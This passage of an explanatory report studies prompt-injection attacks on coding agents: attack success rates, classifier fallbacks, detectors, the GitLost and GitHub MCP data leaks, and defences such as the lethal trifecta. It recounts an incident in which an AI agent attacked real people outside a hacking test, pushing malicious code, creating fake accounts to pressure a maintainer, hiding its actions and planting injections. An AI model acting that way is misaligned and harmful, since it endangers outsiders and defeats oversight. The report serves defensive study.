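Anthropic regards the setup as highly permissive and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, as if the stranger who wrote issue 212 had a copy of Ines's repository, her agent and her exact request. It also had 200 tries, and Ines would notice 200 strange issues. Both points are fair, but the second is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can make one attempt at each of 200 projects, so no maintainer sees more than one. That attacker does lose the chance to tune the text to each target.

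Training Shade on earlier Claude models could also distort the ranking. A new model that resembles those earlier models will look worse than one that doesn't, even if both would resist other attackers equally well. Anthropic doesn't say which earlier models Shade was trained on.

Sonnet 5 was the least capable of the four models and, before detectors were applied, the hardest to hijack in these coding tests. This doesn't establish that capability makes a coding agent more vulnerable, because the order was nearly reversed in a third Shade test, on 14 computer-use scenarios. With thinking on, attacks in that test succeeded 0.07% of the time against Fable 5.1, 0.18% against Opus 5, 2.25% against Sonnet 5 and 2.50% against Fable 5. In the coding tests with the older attacker, Sonnet 5 was also the only model that answered every request itself.

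### Thinking helped one model and hurt another

Thinking cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but raised it against Opus 5 from 84.94% to 90.93%. This looks like the pattern Jia and colleagues found in their replayed tasks, where thinking made some models less vulnerable and others more so.

With the older attacker, however, both effects reversed. Thinking lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 and doubled it for Sonnet 5. The doubling is weak evidence, because it means about 24 successes instead of 12 in 8,000 attempts, and the successes came from a handful of scenarios. Still, if the effect changes direction with the attacker, its direction can't be a fixed property of Opus 5. Thinking may help against clumsy attacks but have no effect, or do slight harm, against attacks that include a good justification, as seemed to happen in the experiments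 of Yin and colleagues. Sonnet 5 doesn't fit this explanation. In the computer-use test, thinking helped both models, and Opus 5's rate fell from 3.57% to 0.18%.

Gray Swan found that its runs "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Both sides of those published comparisons therefore used thinking. The September figures use the corrected settings.

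### When an older model answers

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved organisations. Fable 5.1 has classifiers, separate programs that look for requests about dangerous biology or hacking. If the cyber classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it as the fallback model, an older or weaker model that takes over when the main one is blocked.

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop people from misusing a very capable model. But an instruction planted by an attacker, such as one to collect credentials and send them somewhere, can look much like a user's request for help with hacking. When the classifier blocks it, the whole request, including the planted text, goes to Opus 4.8.

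That happened constantly in the coding tests. The September results were the first in which Anthropic left the fallback on throughout, and they can be split by which model answered. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published rates and are approximate.

| Test of Fable 5.1, without injection detectors | Share that fell back | Attacks that succeeded on a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
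|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Web browsing | 16% | 21 of about 175 | 8 of about 925 |

So the 56.87% in the earlier table is hardly a measurement of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did not follow the planted text in any of the 2,826 requests it answered. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, which followed the text nearly nine times in ten.

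A developer writing as paddo (2026) objects in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that this arrangement sends the most dangerous-looking requests to the model least able to handle them. He concedes that the classifier is supposed to react to such attacks, so the heavy use of the fallback was not a malfunction. But he argues that a customer who buys the whole combination gets the resistance of its weakest part. Anthropic says it is working on how its different classifiers interact.

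The fallback also links capability to risk, however the stronger model itself behaves. Fable 5.1 needs a strict cyber classifier because it is good at hacking. Sonnet 5 is less capable, and none of its requests fell back in the test with the older attacker. Upgrading to a more capable model can therefore leave a developer with a less resistant agent for part of the work, even if the new model is more resistant than the old one.

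Anthropic could refuse blocked requests outright instead of passing them to a fallback model. In the test with the stronger attacker, that would have cut the attack success rate to zero but left about 64% of requests unanswered. The share would be smaller in ordinary work but still noticeable, because the classifiers also react to harmless tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Paddo points to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, none of them about security. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to its classifiers.

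### What 2,826 direct answers can prove

None of the attacks succeeded in the 2,826 direct answers, but these weren't a random sample of the attacks. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may well have included the attacks most likely to work. If the sample had been random and the trials independent, the true success rate would very probably be below about 0.1%.

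The split in the table doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 could resist every attack or only those the classifier missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the attacks in a test are crude and half are good, and that Fable 5.1 would resist every crude one and fall for every good one. If the classifier happened to catch all the good ones, Fable 5.1 would have a perfect record on the rest, just as it would if it could resist everything.

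The selection effect could be worse than that. If the classifier also reacts to what the model starts to write, any run in which Fable 5.1 began to obey a hacking instruction could have been passed to Opus 4.8 and counted as a failure of the fallback. Fable 5.1's own results would then include only the runs in which it behaved well.

Some of the evidence does favour Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker also breached Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly, in the answers that those models gave themselves, so their classifiers let through some attacks that were good enough to work. For Opus 5 the number must have been large, unless nearly everything fell back. Anthropic gives its fallback share only for the older attacker, where it was 57%. If the share was the same for the stronger one, then even if every one of those requests was breached, Opus 5 itself must have failed in at least

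$$\frac{0.909-0.57}{1-0.57}\approx 79\%$$

of the requests it answered. Going from 79% to zero between two models is a big improvement to put down to selection alone. It isn't out of the question, because Fable 5.1's classifier is more easily triggered than Opus 5's and would have removed more.

The results for the older attacker also suggest that it matters which requests fall back. Against that attacker, Opus 4.8 failed at least twice as often on requests it took over from Fable 5.1 as on those it took over from Opus 5. It failed on 9.77% of the requests from Fable 5.1, and it can't have failed on more than about 4.7% of those from Opus 5, since the overall rate for Opus 5 was only 2.68%.

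In the other tests, Fable 5.1 itself followed planted instructions in eight browsing attempts, one computer-use attempt and four runs of the fixed attacks. The fallback models failed in roughly 12% of their browsing attempts, compared with 0.9% for Fable 5.1, though here too the classifier had chosen which attempts they handled. With the fixed attacks, there was no difference between Fable 5.1 and the fallback models.

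The obvious experiment is to run all 8,000 attacks on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, with the cyber classifier off, and then on Opus 4.8 alone. Testing both models on every attack would remove the selection effect. Gray Swan can't do this because Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on. Anthropic cites security, and it is sensible to be careful with a very capable model without safeguards, but the rule makes the model harder for outsiders to evaluate.

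An earlier result, obtained without fallback models, gives a rough idea of what such a test might show. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes Anthropic's June system card for an adaptive coding test with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, so the newer model's rate was about one fifth of the older model's.

By September, the rate for Fable 5 was 9.70%. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, was answering 99% of the requests by then, so the rate should have been about 2.1% if nothing else had changed. The attacker, the scenarios or the settings must also have been different.

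### Injection detectors and auto mode

In many of its products, Anthropic supplements the model's own defenses with injection detectors, which it calls probes. The probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or the text of an issue, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it.

| Model | Thinking | Stronger attacker, detectors off | Detectors on | Scenarios breached, detectors on |
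|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 84.94% | 17.00% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | On | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 40.30% | 37.51% | 40 of 40 |

The detectors cut the rate for Opus 5 to a fifth and the rate for Fable 5.1 to less than a quarter, which put Fable 5.1 in first place. They had little effect on the rate for Sonnet 5. Perhaps Sonnet 5 already ignores the attacks that are easy to detect, so the detectors mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway. This is a guess, but it would explain why combining two defences that each look good can help less than expected.

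But the last column shows that even with detectors, the attacker eventually got through in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios with every model. At a success rate of 12.80% per attempt, an attacker would need about eight tries on average, if every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Detectors of this strength make an attack slower and more likely to be noticed, but they don't stop an attacker who can keep trying.

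Claude Code has another layer called auto mode, which has been the default since mid-August 2026. In this mode, a second classifier replaces most human approvals of commands by checking the agent's tool calls and blocking those that seem dangerous. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both this classifier and the detectors independently, since the detectors check the agent's inputs rather than its tool calls.

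How much that helps depends on whether the two layers miss the same attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detectors miss 20% of attacks and the classifier misses 10%. Then 2% of attacks get past both layers if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do if every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the detectors. An instruction that reads like a normal step in the user's task, and leads to a command that looks like one, may well get past both.

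Anthropic's own figures for auto mode come from web browsing. Its testers made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks they had first developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model, thinking on | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |

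The 0.09% came from a single attack on Fable 5, which succeeded after a fallback to Opus 4.8. The attacks were again fixed, and they had been written against another model without auto mode active.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code with prompt injections. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts worked. Boris Cherny of Anthropic presented this as evidence that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to approximately zero.

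The security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, then tested that result with an attack designed for this setup. The user asked only for a summary of a website, but the attack ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. It worked 60 to 80% of the time in a small number of tries.

Both results can be true, because Trajectory Labs measured an average over 72 scenarios, while wunderwuzzi looked for one weak point. The second result deserves more weight for a developer deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, even though the sample is small, because a real attacker can reuse a weak point until someone fixes it.

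### Why the figures are hard to compare

These rates are hard to compare with those of other companies, because there are even more differences between companies than within Anthropic's own results. Comparisons within Anthropic's results are already often misleading, as the three very different figures for Fable 5 on adaptive coding tests show (0.41%, 9.70% and 86.87%, all within three months).

The safeguards differed between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with blocking classifiers and fallbacks but without injection detectors. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which Anthropic notes may or may not include extra protection. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% may therefore describe the model alone or a protected system, while Fable 5.1's 1.0% may describe a protected system that combines two models.

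The tests also use different attackers. Shade was trained on Claude models, so its success rate against Claude is weak evidence of how another company's model would do against an attacker trained on that model. A company that tests only with fixed attacks will publish lower attack success rates than one that trains an attacker on the test, so it may look safer because it tested less.

The result also depends on the unit of measurement. With the stronger attacker and detectors on, Fable 5.1's result is 12.80% per attempt or 90% per scenario. Outside testers also have to choose what to count as the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published two scores for Fable 5, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

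A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's audits of general behaviour, in which investigators looked at the model's internal activity. The model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These were not injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test may be more suspicious of planted text, which would make laboratory attack success rates too low, or less careful because nothing real is at stake, which would make them too high.

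Anthropic has since replaced most of these models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model compared, so resistance to prompt injection and refusal of harmful requests don't necessarily improve together. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, one underlying model with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version, so testers of Fable 5.2 also need to record which model gave each answer.

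## The UK test of Claude Mythos 5: what a capable agent does on its own initiative

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It attacked people outside the test because it was trying to solve the exercise AISI had set, not because anyone had hijacked it with planted text. The case therefore shows how far a capable agent may go in pursuit of a goal, but not how often an outsider can take over an agent. A hijacked agent would use the same abilities to pursue an attacker's goal.

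### An exercise that reached real people

The exercise was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Mythos 5 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5, but with looser safeguards.

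AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. AISI counted 19 separate actions beyond those limits, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent submitted a pull request with malicious code to a public project, researched its maintainers, and created several fake accounts to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also used a file-transfer service to send people messages and files, to try to get them or their coding agents to run the code.

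The agent also wrote prompt injections, leaving instructions where it expected other people's coding agents to read them. Text planted in an issue can therefore come from an agent that nobody told to attack.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

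AISI's own setup contributed to the agent's misbehaviour. The exercise was hard, nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

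During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident was an understandable mistake. AISI tested this by replaying the attack from the moment before the agent submitted its malicious code.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that had replaced the agent's earlier context and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These additions suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the agent continue, while another model made up the tool results so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the agent directly about its situation.

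With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Information about the victim changed the agent's answers but not its actions, whereas an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. A developer like Ines would therefore be unwise to rely on an agent to infer her limits from the facts. The prohibition still failed 12% of the time in this test, although one in the user's own request might work better than one in a summary.

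The agent's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. It took the project's CLAUDE.md file as a sign that an AI ran the account, though many human programmers use Claude. It pointed out that the project suited the theme of the exercise, though it had found the project by searching GitHub for that theme. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

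They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. Their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they had no access to the training process. If they are right, the agent may readily accept a convenient excuse supplied by an attacker. That would be consistent with the success of injections that present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task.

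### Newer models in the same position

AISI then built 100 simulated exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and attacking someone outside the exercise offered a way forward. It ran each one several times and recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
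| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Each run began from a situation likely to encourage an attack, and the cyber safeguards were off, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary work. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because that model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

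More capable models attacked more often in two of the comparisons, from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that some weaker models held back mainly because they saw no workable attack. If so, GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't show that it would behave well if it were more capable. Anthropic's later models don't fit the pattern, since they are highly capable but made very few attacks.

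Those later models may have learned to respect limits, or they may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the later models' behaviour to better alignment. That seems fair, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would produce the same results.

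GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful if real people had been involved. But Mythos 5 had also declared people simulated when they were real.

Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for similar behaviour and found four cases where Claude models had broken into real systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). All four occurred in hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. This suggests that such behaviour is rare, although many of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for it.

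### Skill at exploiting flaws

A more capable agent can do more damage if it is hijacked. It may have more skill at finding and exploiting flaws, more persistence when blocked, or more reach, meaning it can act for longer, in more places and without supervision.

The evidence for skill is the clearest. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic compares the model with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, all three without safeguards.

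| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Find a flaw without hints and crash the program | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Get from such a flaw to writing in the program's memory, or further | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Build a full working exploit for Firefox 147 | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The three models are much closer at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 22. Opus 4.8 often got partial control of the program but could rarely go on to run its own code.

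The 88% Firefox figure comes from a test that was easier than breaking into a real browser. The test supplied crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, told the agent which kind to start from, and left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of protection. When Mythos 5 had to find flaws itself in about 830 test targets, it reached the highest grade, control over what the program does next, on only 13.

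These abilities are still improving quickly. In AISI's tests for the June system card, no model had completed a simulated company network with basic security defences. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

Most of the attacks on coding agents described earlier did not require this kind of skill. It would matter more against a harness that keeps credentials out of the agent's reach, because a sufficiently skilled agent might find a way past protections like Copilot's without a researcher such as Guan finding it first.

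Fable 5's cyber classifier removes much of this skill. It flagged 407 of 410 attempts in one set of exploit tests, and when it flags an attempt, Opus 4.8 takes over. This fallback made the agent more likely to follow planted text in the laboratory tests, but it would also make the agent much worse at building an exploit. That offers little protection if the attacker only wants a token from an unprotected file. The classifier also took 27 turns on average to react, which leaves time for a simple theft.

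### Persistence when something blocks the way

A persistent agent can fall into a trap while fixing an ordinary error, as in the 0DIN demonstration. In the UK test, the agent's persistence endangered other people. It used the Tor anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and when people objected to its code, it tried to hide what it had done.

Obstacles sometimes stopped Mythos 5. In one simulated run, it couldn't send email because the network blocked the usual port, and it couldn't create a GitHub account because of a captcha. It concluded that its plan could not work unless the project happened to publish a new release, but it did not decide that the plan was wrong.

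Repeated attempts raise an agent's chance of success, just as they raise an attacker's. In a hypothetical case where each route to the goal had an independent 10% chance of working, an agent that tried 20 routes would have an 88% chance of success. Real routes often fail for the same reason, such as a blocked network, so the benefit is usually smaller.

Anthropic has one measurement that varies persistence while keeping the task fixed. It uses ExploitBench, a test in which the agent tries to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and can earn up to 16 points for each. In one version, the harness prompted Mythos 5 to keep trying when it stopped early, which raised its average score only from 10.44 to 10.75. Mythos 5 may seldom give up early, or it may have stopped only where more effort would not have helped.

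Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside testing in which an agent also persisted against a person. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that the altered Cline release installed. After a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected its pull request, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. Ordinary contributors also argue with maintainers, but an agent can do this to many maintainers with very little effort.

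### Reach across time and across agents

The unsanctioned actions in the UK test took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring produced an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on this and similar incidents: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute has since added live monitoring of each test.

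The attack also spread beyond one agent. A Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and explained how to use the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI had set the agents up to work independently, but they could pass information to later agents through GitHub.

A coding agent may be designed to keep memory between sessions. If planted text gets into a saved note or a rule file, it can influence later sessions that never open the original issue, as in Meged's attack on Codex. Subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job, could try several approaches at once, and each might have access to the user's credentials.

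AISI assigned every task in its test, so the results give no direct evidence about proactive agents that start work on a schedule. Such agents can increase exposure by reading the same planted text repeatedly. Suppose Ines's agent rereads all open issues every night, and one issue contains an instruction that the agent follows 0.5% of the time. If the nights were independent, a single post would give the attacker a 39% chance of success within 100 nights. The real chance is probably lower, since the same model often responds to the same text in the same way. But the attacker doesn't have to do anything more, and most planted attacks in the GitHub census were still online months later.

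An unattended agent also has longer to do damage. Ines may notice that the agent is creating accounts instead of fixing dates if she is at her desk, but if it starts at midnight, it can finish before she wakes up.

### Hijacked agents that fail to finish

In 2025, many hijacked agents weren't competent enough to do much harm. WASP, a benchmark from that year, put prompt injections into working copies of websites such as GitLab and asked agents to do small jobs there. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains, it measures how often agents turned to the attacker's task at any point (the intermediate rate) and how often they completed it (the end-to-end rate).

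*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports attack success rates of 16% to 86% for mainstream web agents on WASP, while *ceLLMate* (2025) describes the end-to-end rate as low. The higher figures must therefore come mostly from agents that began the attacker's task without finishing it.

One reason may be the length of the tasks. An attacker might want the agent to create an access token in GitLab, which means finding the right page, filling in a form and submitting it. If a task has 12 steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task only 7% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 78% of the time. Real agents don't have the same error rate at every step, and a good one can correct its mistakes, but the calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability can remove most of the protection that came from the agent's failures.

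WASP also made some attacks easy to avoid. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent could post the comment the user wanted without reading the issue that contained the injection. The issue also had a suspicious default title, "A note from a gentleman thief". The paper's tougher version uses a less suspicious title and makes the agent read the issue to decide which of two comments to post. A low score on the original may therefore result from agents not reading the injection or from a clumsy attack, as well as from agents failing to complete the attacker's task.

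*ceLLMate* tested its defence by replacing the hijacked agent with scripts that carried out all of WASP's GitLab attacks perfectly. Anyone designing a defence now can sensibly assume that a hijacked agent will succeed at the attack, because a system that is safe only when its agent fails becomes less safe as the agent improves.

An agent's incompetence no longer protects against attacks that involve only a short task, as GPT-5's results in the INFUSE tests suggested. The attack on Cline required the agent to run only a single command, which any plausible coding agent can do.

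Long tasks with real obstacles still offer some protection, because even a capable agent can fail to complete them. Mythos 5 failed to reach the delivery stage in 40% of AISI's simulated runs, mainly because of practical barriers such as captchas, blocked ports and sceptical reviewers. These barriers differ from the confusion that stopped the web agents of 2025 because other people put them there. A better model doesn't automatically remove them, though it may find a way round them.

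The Firefox results show how quickly the remaining protection can disappear. Much like the early web agents, Opus 4.8 could start an exploit but seldom complete one. Mythos 5, released while Opus 4.8 was still Anthropic's latest Opus model, completed ten times as many exploits.

### When initiative protects the user

An agent that acts without waiting for instructions can also investigate something suspicious, stop and warn its user. Datadog's triage agent recognised the hackerbot-claw attacks, and Codex caught a malicious installation command in one of the runs in *Beyond the Payload*. An agent that did only what its instructions required might have missed both.

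In one run of the UK simulations, Opus 5 refused to take its next step because it recognised that the step would hijack an unrelated public project. In the replays of the original incident, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

Investigating didn't always prevent an attack. In another replay, Opus 5 identified the risk to real people and weighed the evidence that the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It then investigated further, concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and attacked. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

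Stopping is also only part of what a user would want. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that gave up the attack in the replays typically left the earlier actions against the maintainer in place. An agent that quietly abandons an attack halfway is better for Ines than one that completes it, but she still needs to know what it did before it stopped.

Initiative is probably most useful when the agent can inspect widely but needs permission to act. GitInject gives mixed evidence for limiting what the agent can do. It tested the same attacks under different restrictions, and found that restricting the agent's tools stopped some attacks but forbidding it to merge stopped none. AISI's replays changed what the agent knew and kept its tools and the 50-turn limit the same. Rerunning them with different limits and permissions would show how much of the harm depends on how much freedom the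 agent has, and whether agents that investigate more also report more.

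## GitLost: limiting the damage when the model is deceived

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security showed that a polite question in a public GitHub issue could make an agent publish the contents of a private repository, even though the agent could only read files and post a comment. Noma named the weakness GitLost.

GitHub had expected attacks like this and put several layers of protection around the agent, so the case is a good test of defences meant to work even after an attacker has deceived the model.

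### A question in a public issue

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project describe an automated job in ordinary English and have an agent carry it out in the build pipeline. GitHub (2026) opened the feature as a public preview on 11 June. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

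Noma's researchers wrote an issue that seemed to come from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. Its action items included questions about the README files of two repositories, one of them private. The agent fetched both files and posted their contents publicly. The private README was only 32 characters long, according to the reply quoted in MCP Directory's *GitLost*, but the researchers could have asked for any file the agent could read.

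Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails failed once the researchers added an ordinary linking word to the request. It is unclear which guardrail the word defeated. Levi writes that it made the model reframe its output instead of refusing, while MCP Directory thinks it got the reply past a separate program that checks the agent's output. The researchers found the wording after repeated attempts, and a model's responses vary between runs, so the word may matter less than the headlines suggest.

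The workflow used Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding test that February. This issue asked a question, and the workflow's job was to respond to issues. The text contained no command to ignore earlier instructions or steal a password. The answer was harmful only because a stranger might be asking and the public would see the reply.

A more skilled agent would have made little difference, since the attack only required it to read two files and write a comment. The possible damage depended on which repositories the agent could read.

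### GitHub's response

Some developers objected that Noma had created the problem itself by giving the agent a token with access to private repositories. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* supports part of this objection. By default, the agent's GitHub tools can read only the current repository and public ones, so a maintainer has to supply extra credentials for other private repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* likewise attributes the leak to excessive permissions combined with a guardrail that the researchers could get around with the right wording.

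MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that the number of organisations with a similar setup is what matters. That number is unknown, but a single token covering all repositories is more convenient than a separate token for each. GitHub's setting for restricting which repositories the agent may read also defaulted to all those the token could reach.

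SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not respond to The Register's questions and had not added a documentation warning that Noma proposed. Forkast reports that GitHub later updated its documentation but issued no security advisory or public statement.

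GitHub did change the software a week after the disclosure. Version 0.82.9, from 13 July, corrected a default policy so that workflows in public repositories could not read private ones through a command-line proxy, according to the notes on GitHub's *v0.82.12* release page. It also added a setting for maintainers who want to let private data flow to public places. The notes don't mention GitLost. GitHub's record of the code change shows that the specification already included the restriction on private repositories, so the work may have begun before the disclosure.

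There are no public reports of attackers using GitLost against a real organisation. An attack would need a public issue, a workflow with broad read access, and a person or automation to assign the issue. The census by Nakibly and Babo would not have found such attacks, because it searched for hidden text and the GitLost request was visible.

### The forerunner and the lethal trifecta

A similar attack had worked more than a year earlier. In a test described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's MCP server and asked Claude to look at the issues in a public repository. One issue contained an attacker's instructions. Claude 4 Opus followed them, read the user's private repositories and put what it found, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, in a public pull request.

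Every tool in the test worked as its developers intended. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by fixing the server, because the danger came from what the agent could do by combining the tools.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this combination a name. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

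- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

An attacker gives the agent instructions through untrusted content, uses the agent's access to private data to obtain something valuable, and receives it through an outbound channel. Removing the untrusted content, the access or the channel blocks this kind of theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. Both GitHub demonstrations had all three.

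An agent can also do harm without stealing data, so Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third item to include any change the agent can make. The rule allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, someone has to supervise the agent, or the system needs another reliable way to check its actions.

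Noma's workflow breaks the rule, but an organisation could divide its work among workflows that follow it.

| Workflow | Reads strangers' text | Reads private data | Publishes or changes things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noma's test workflow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer public issues from public documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compare bug reports with private code, for staff to read | Yes | Yes | No |
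| Update public documentation from reviewed private code | No | Yes | Yes |

Following the rule doesn't make an agent safe. Willison objected that Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to make changes "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". An outsider's text and the ability to run commands were enough to start the Cline attack, which could have damaged other systems even if the triage agent had held no private data.

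The boundary between sessions can also fail, as it did in Meged's attack on Codex. Starting a new session helps only if the harness controls what carries over from the old one.

### Which defences would have stopped GitLost?

The defences below address different parts of the attack. Their drawbacks depend on what the agent is for. For example, an organisation that never wanted its agent to read across repositories loses nothing by blocking that access.

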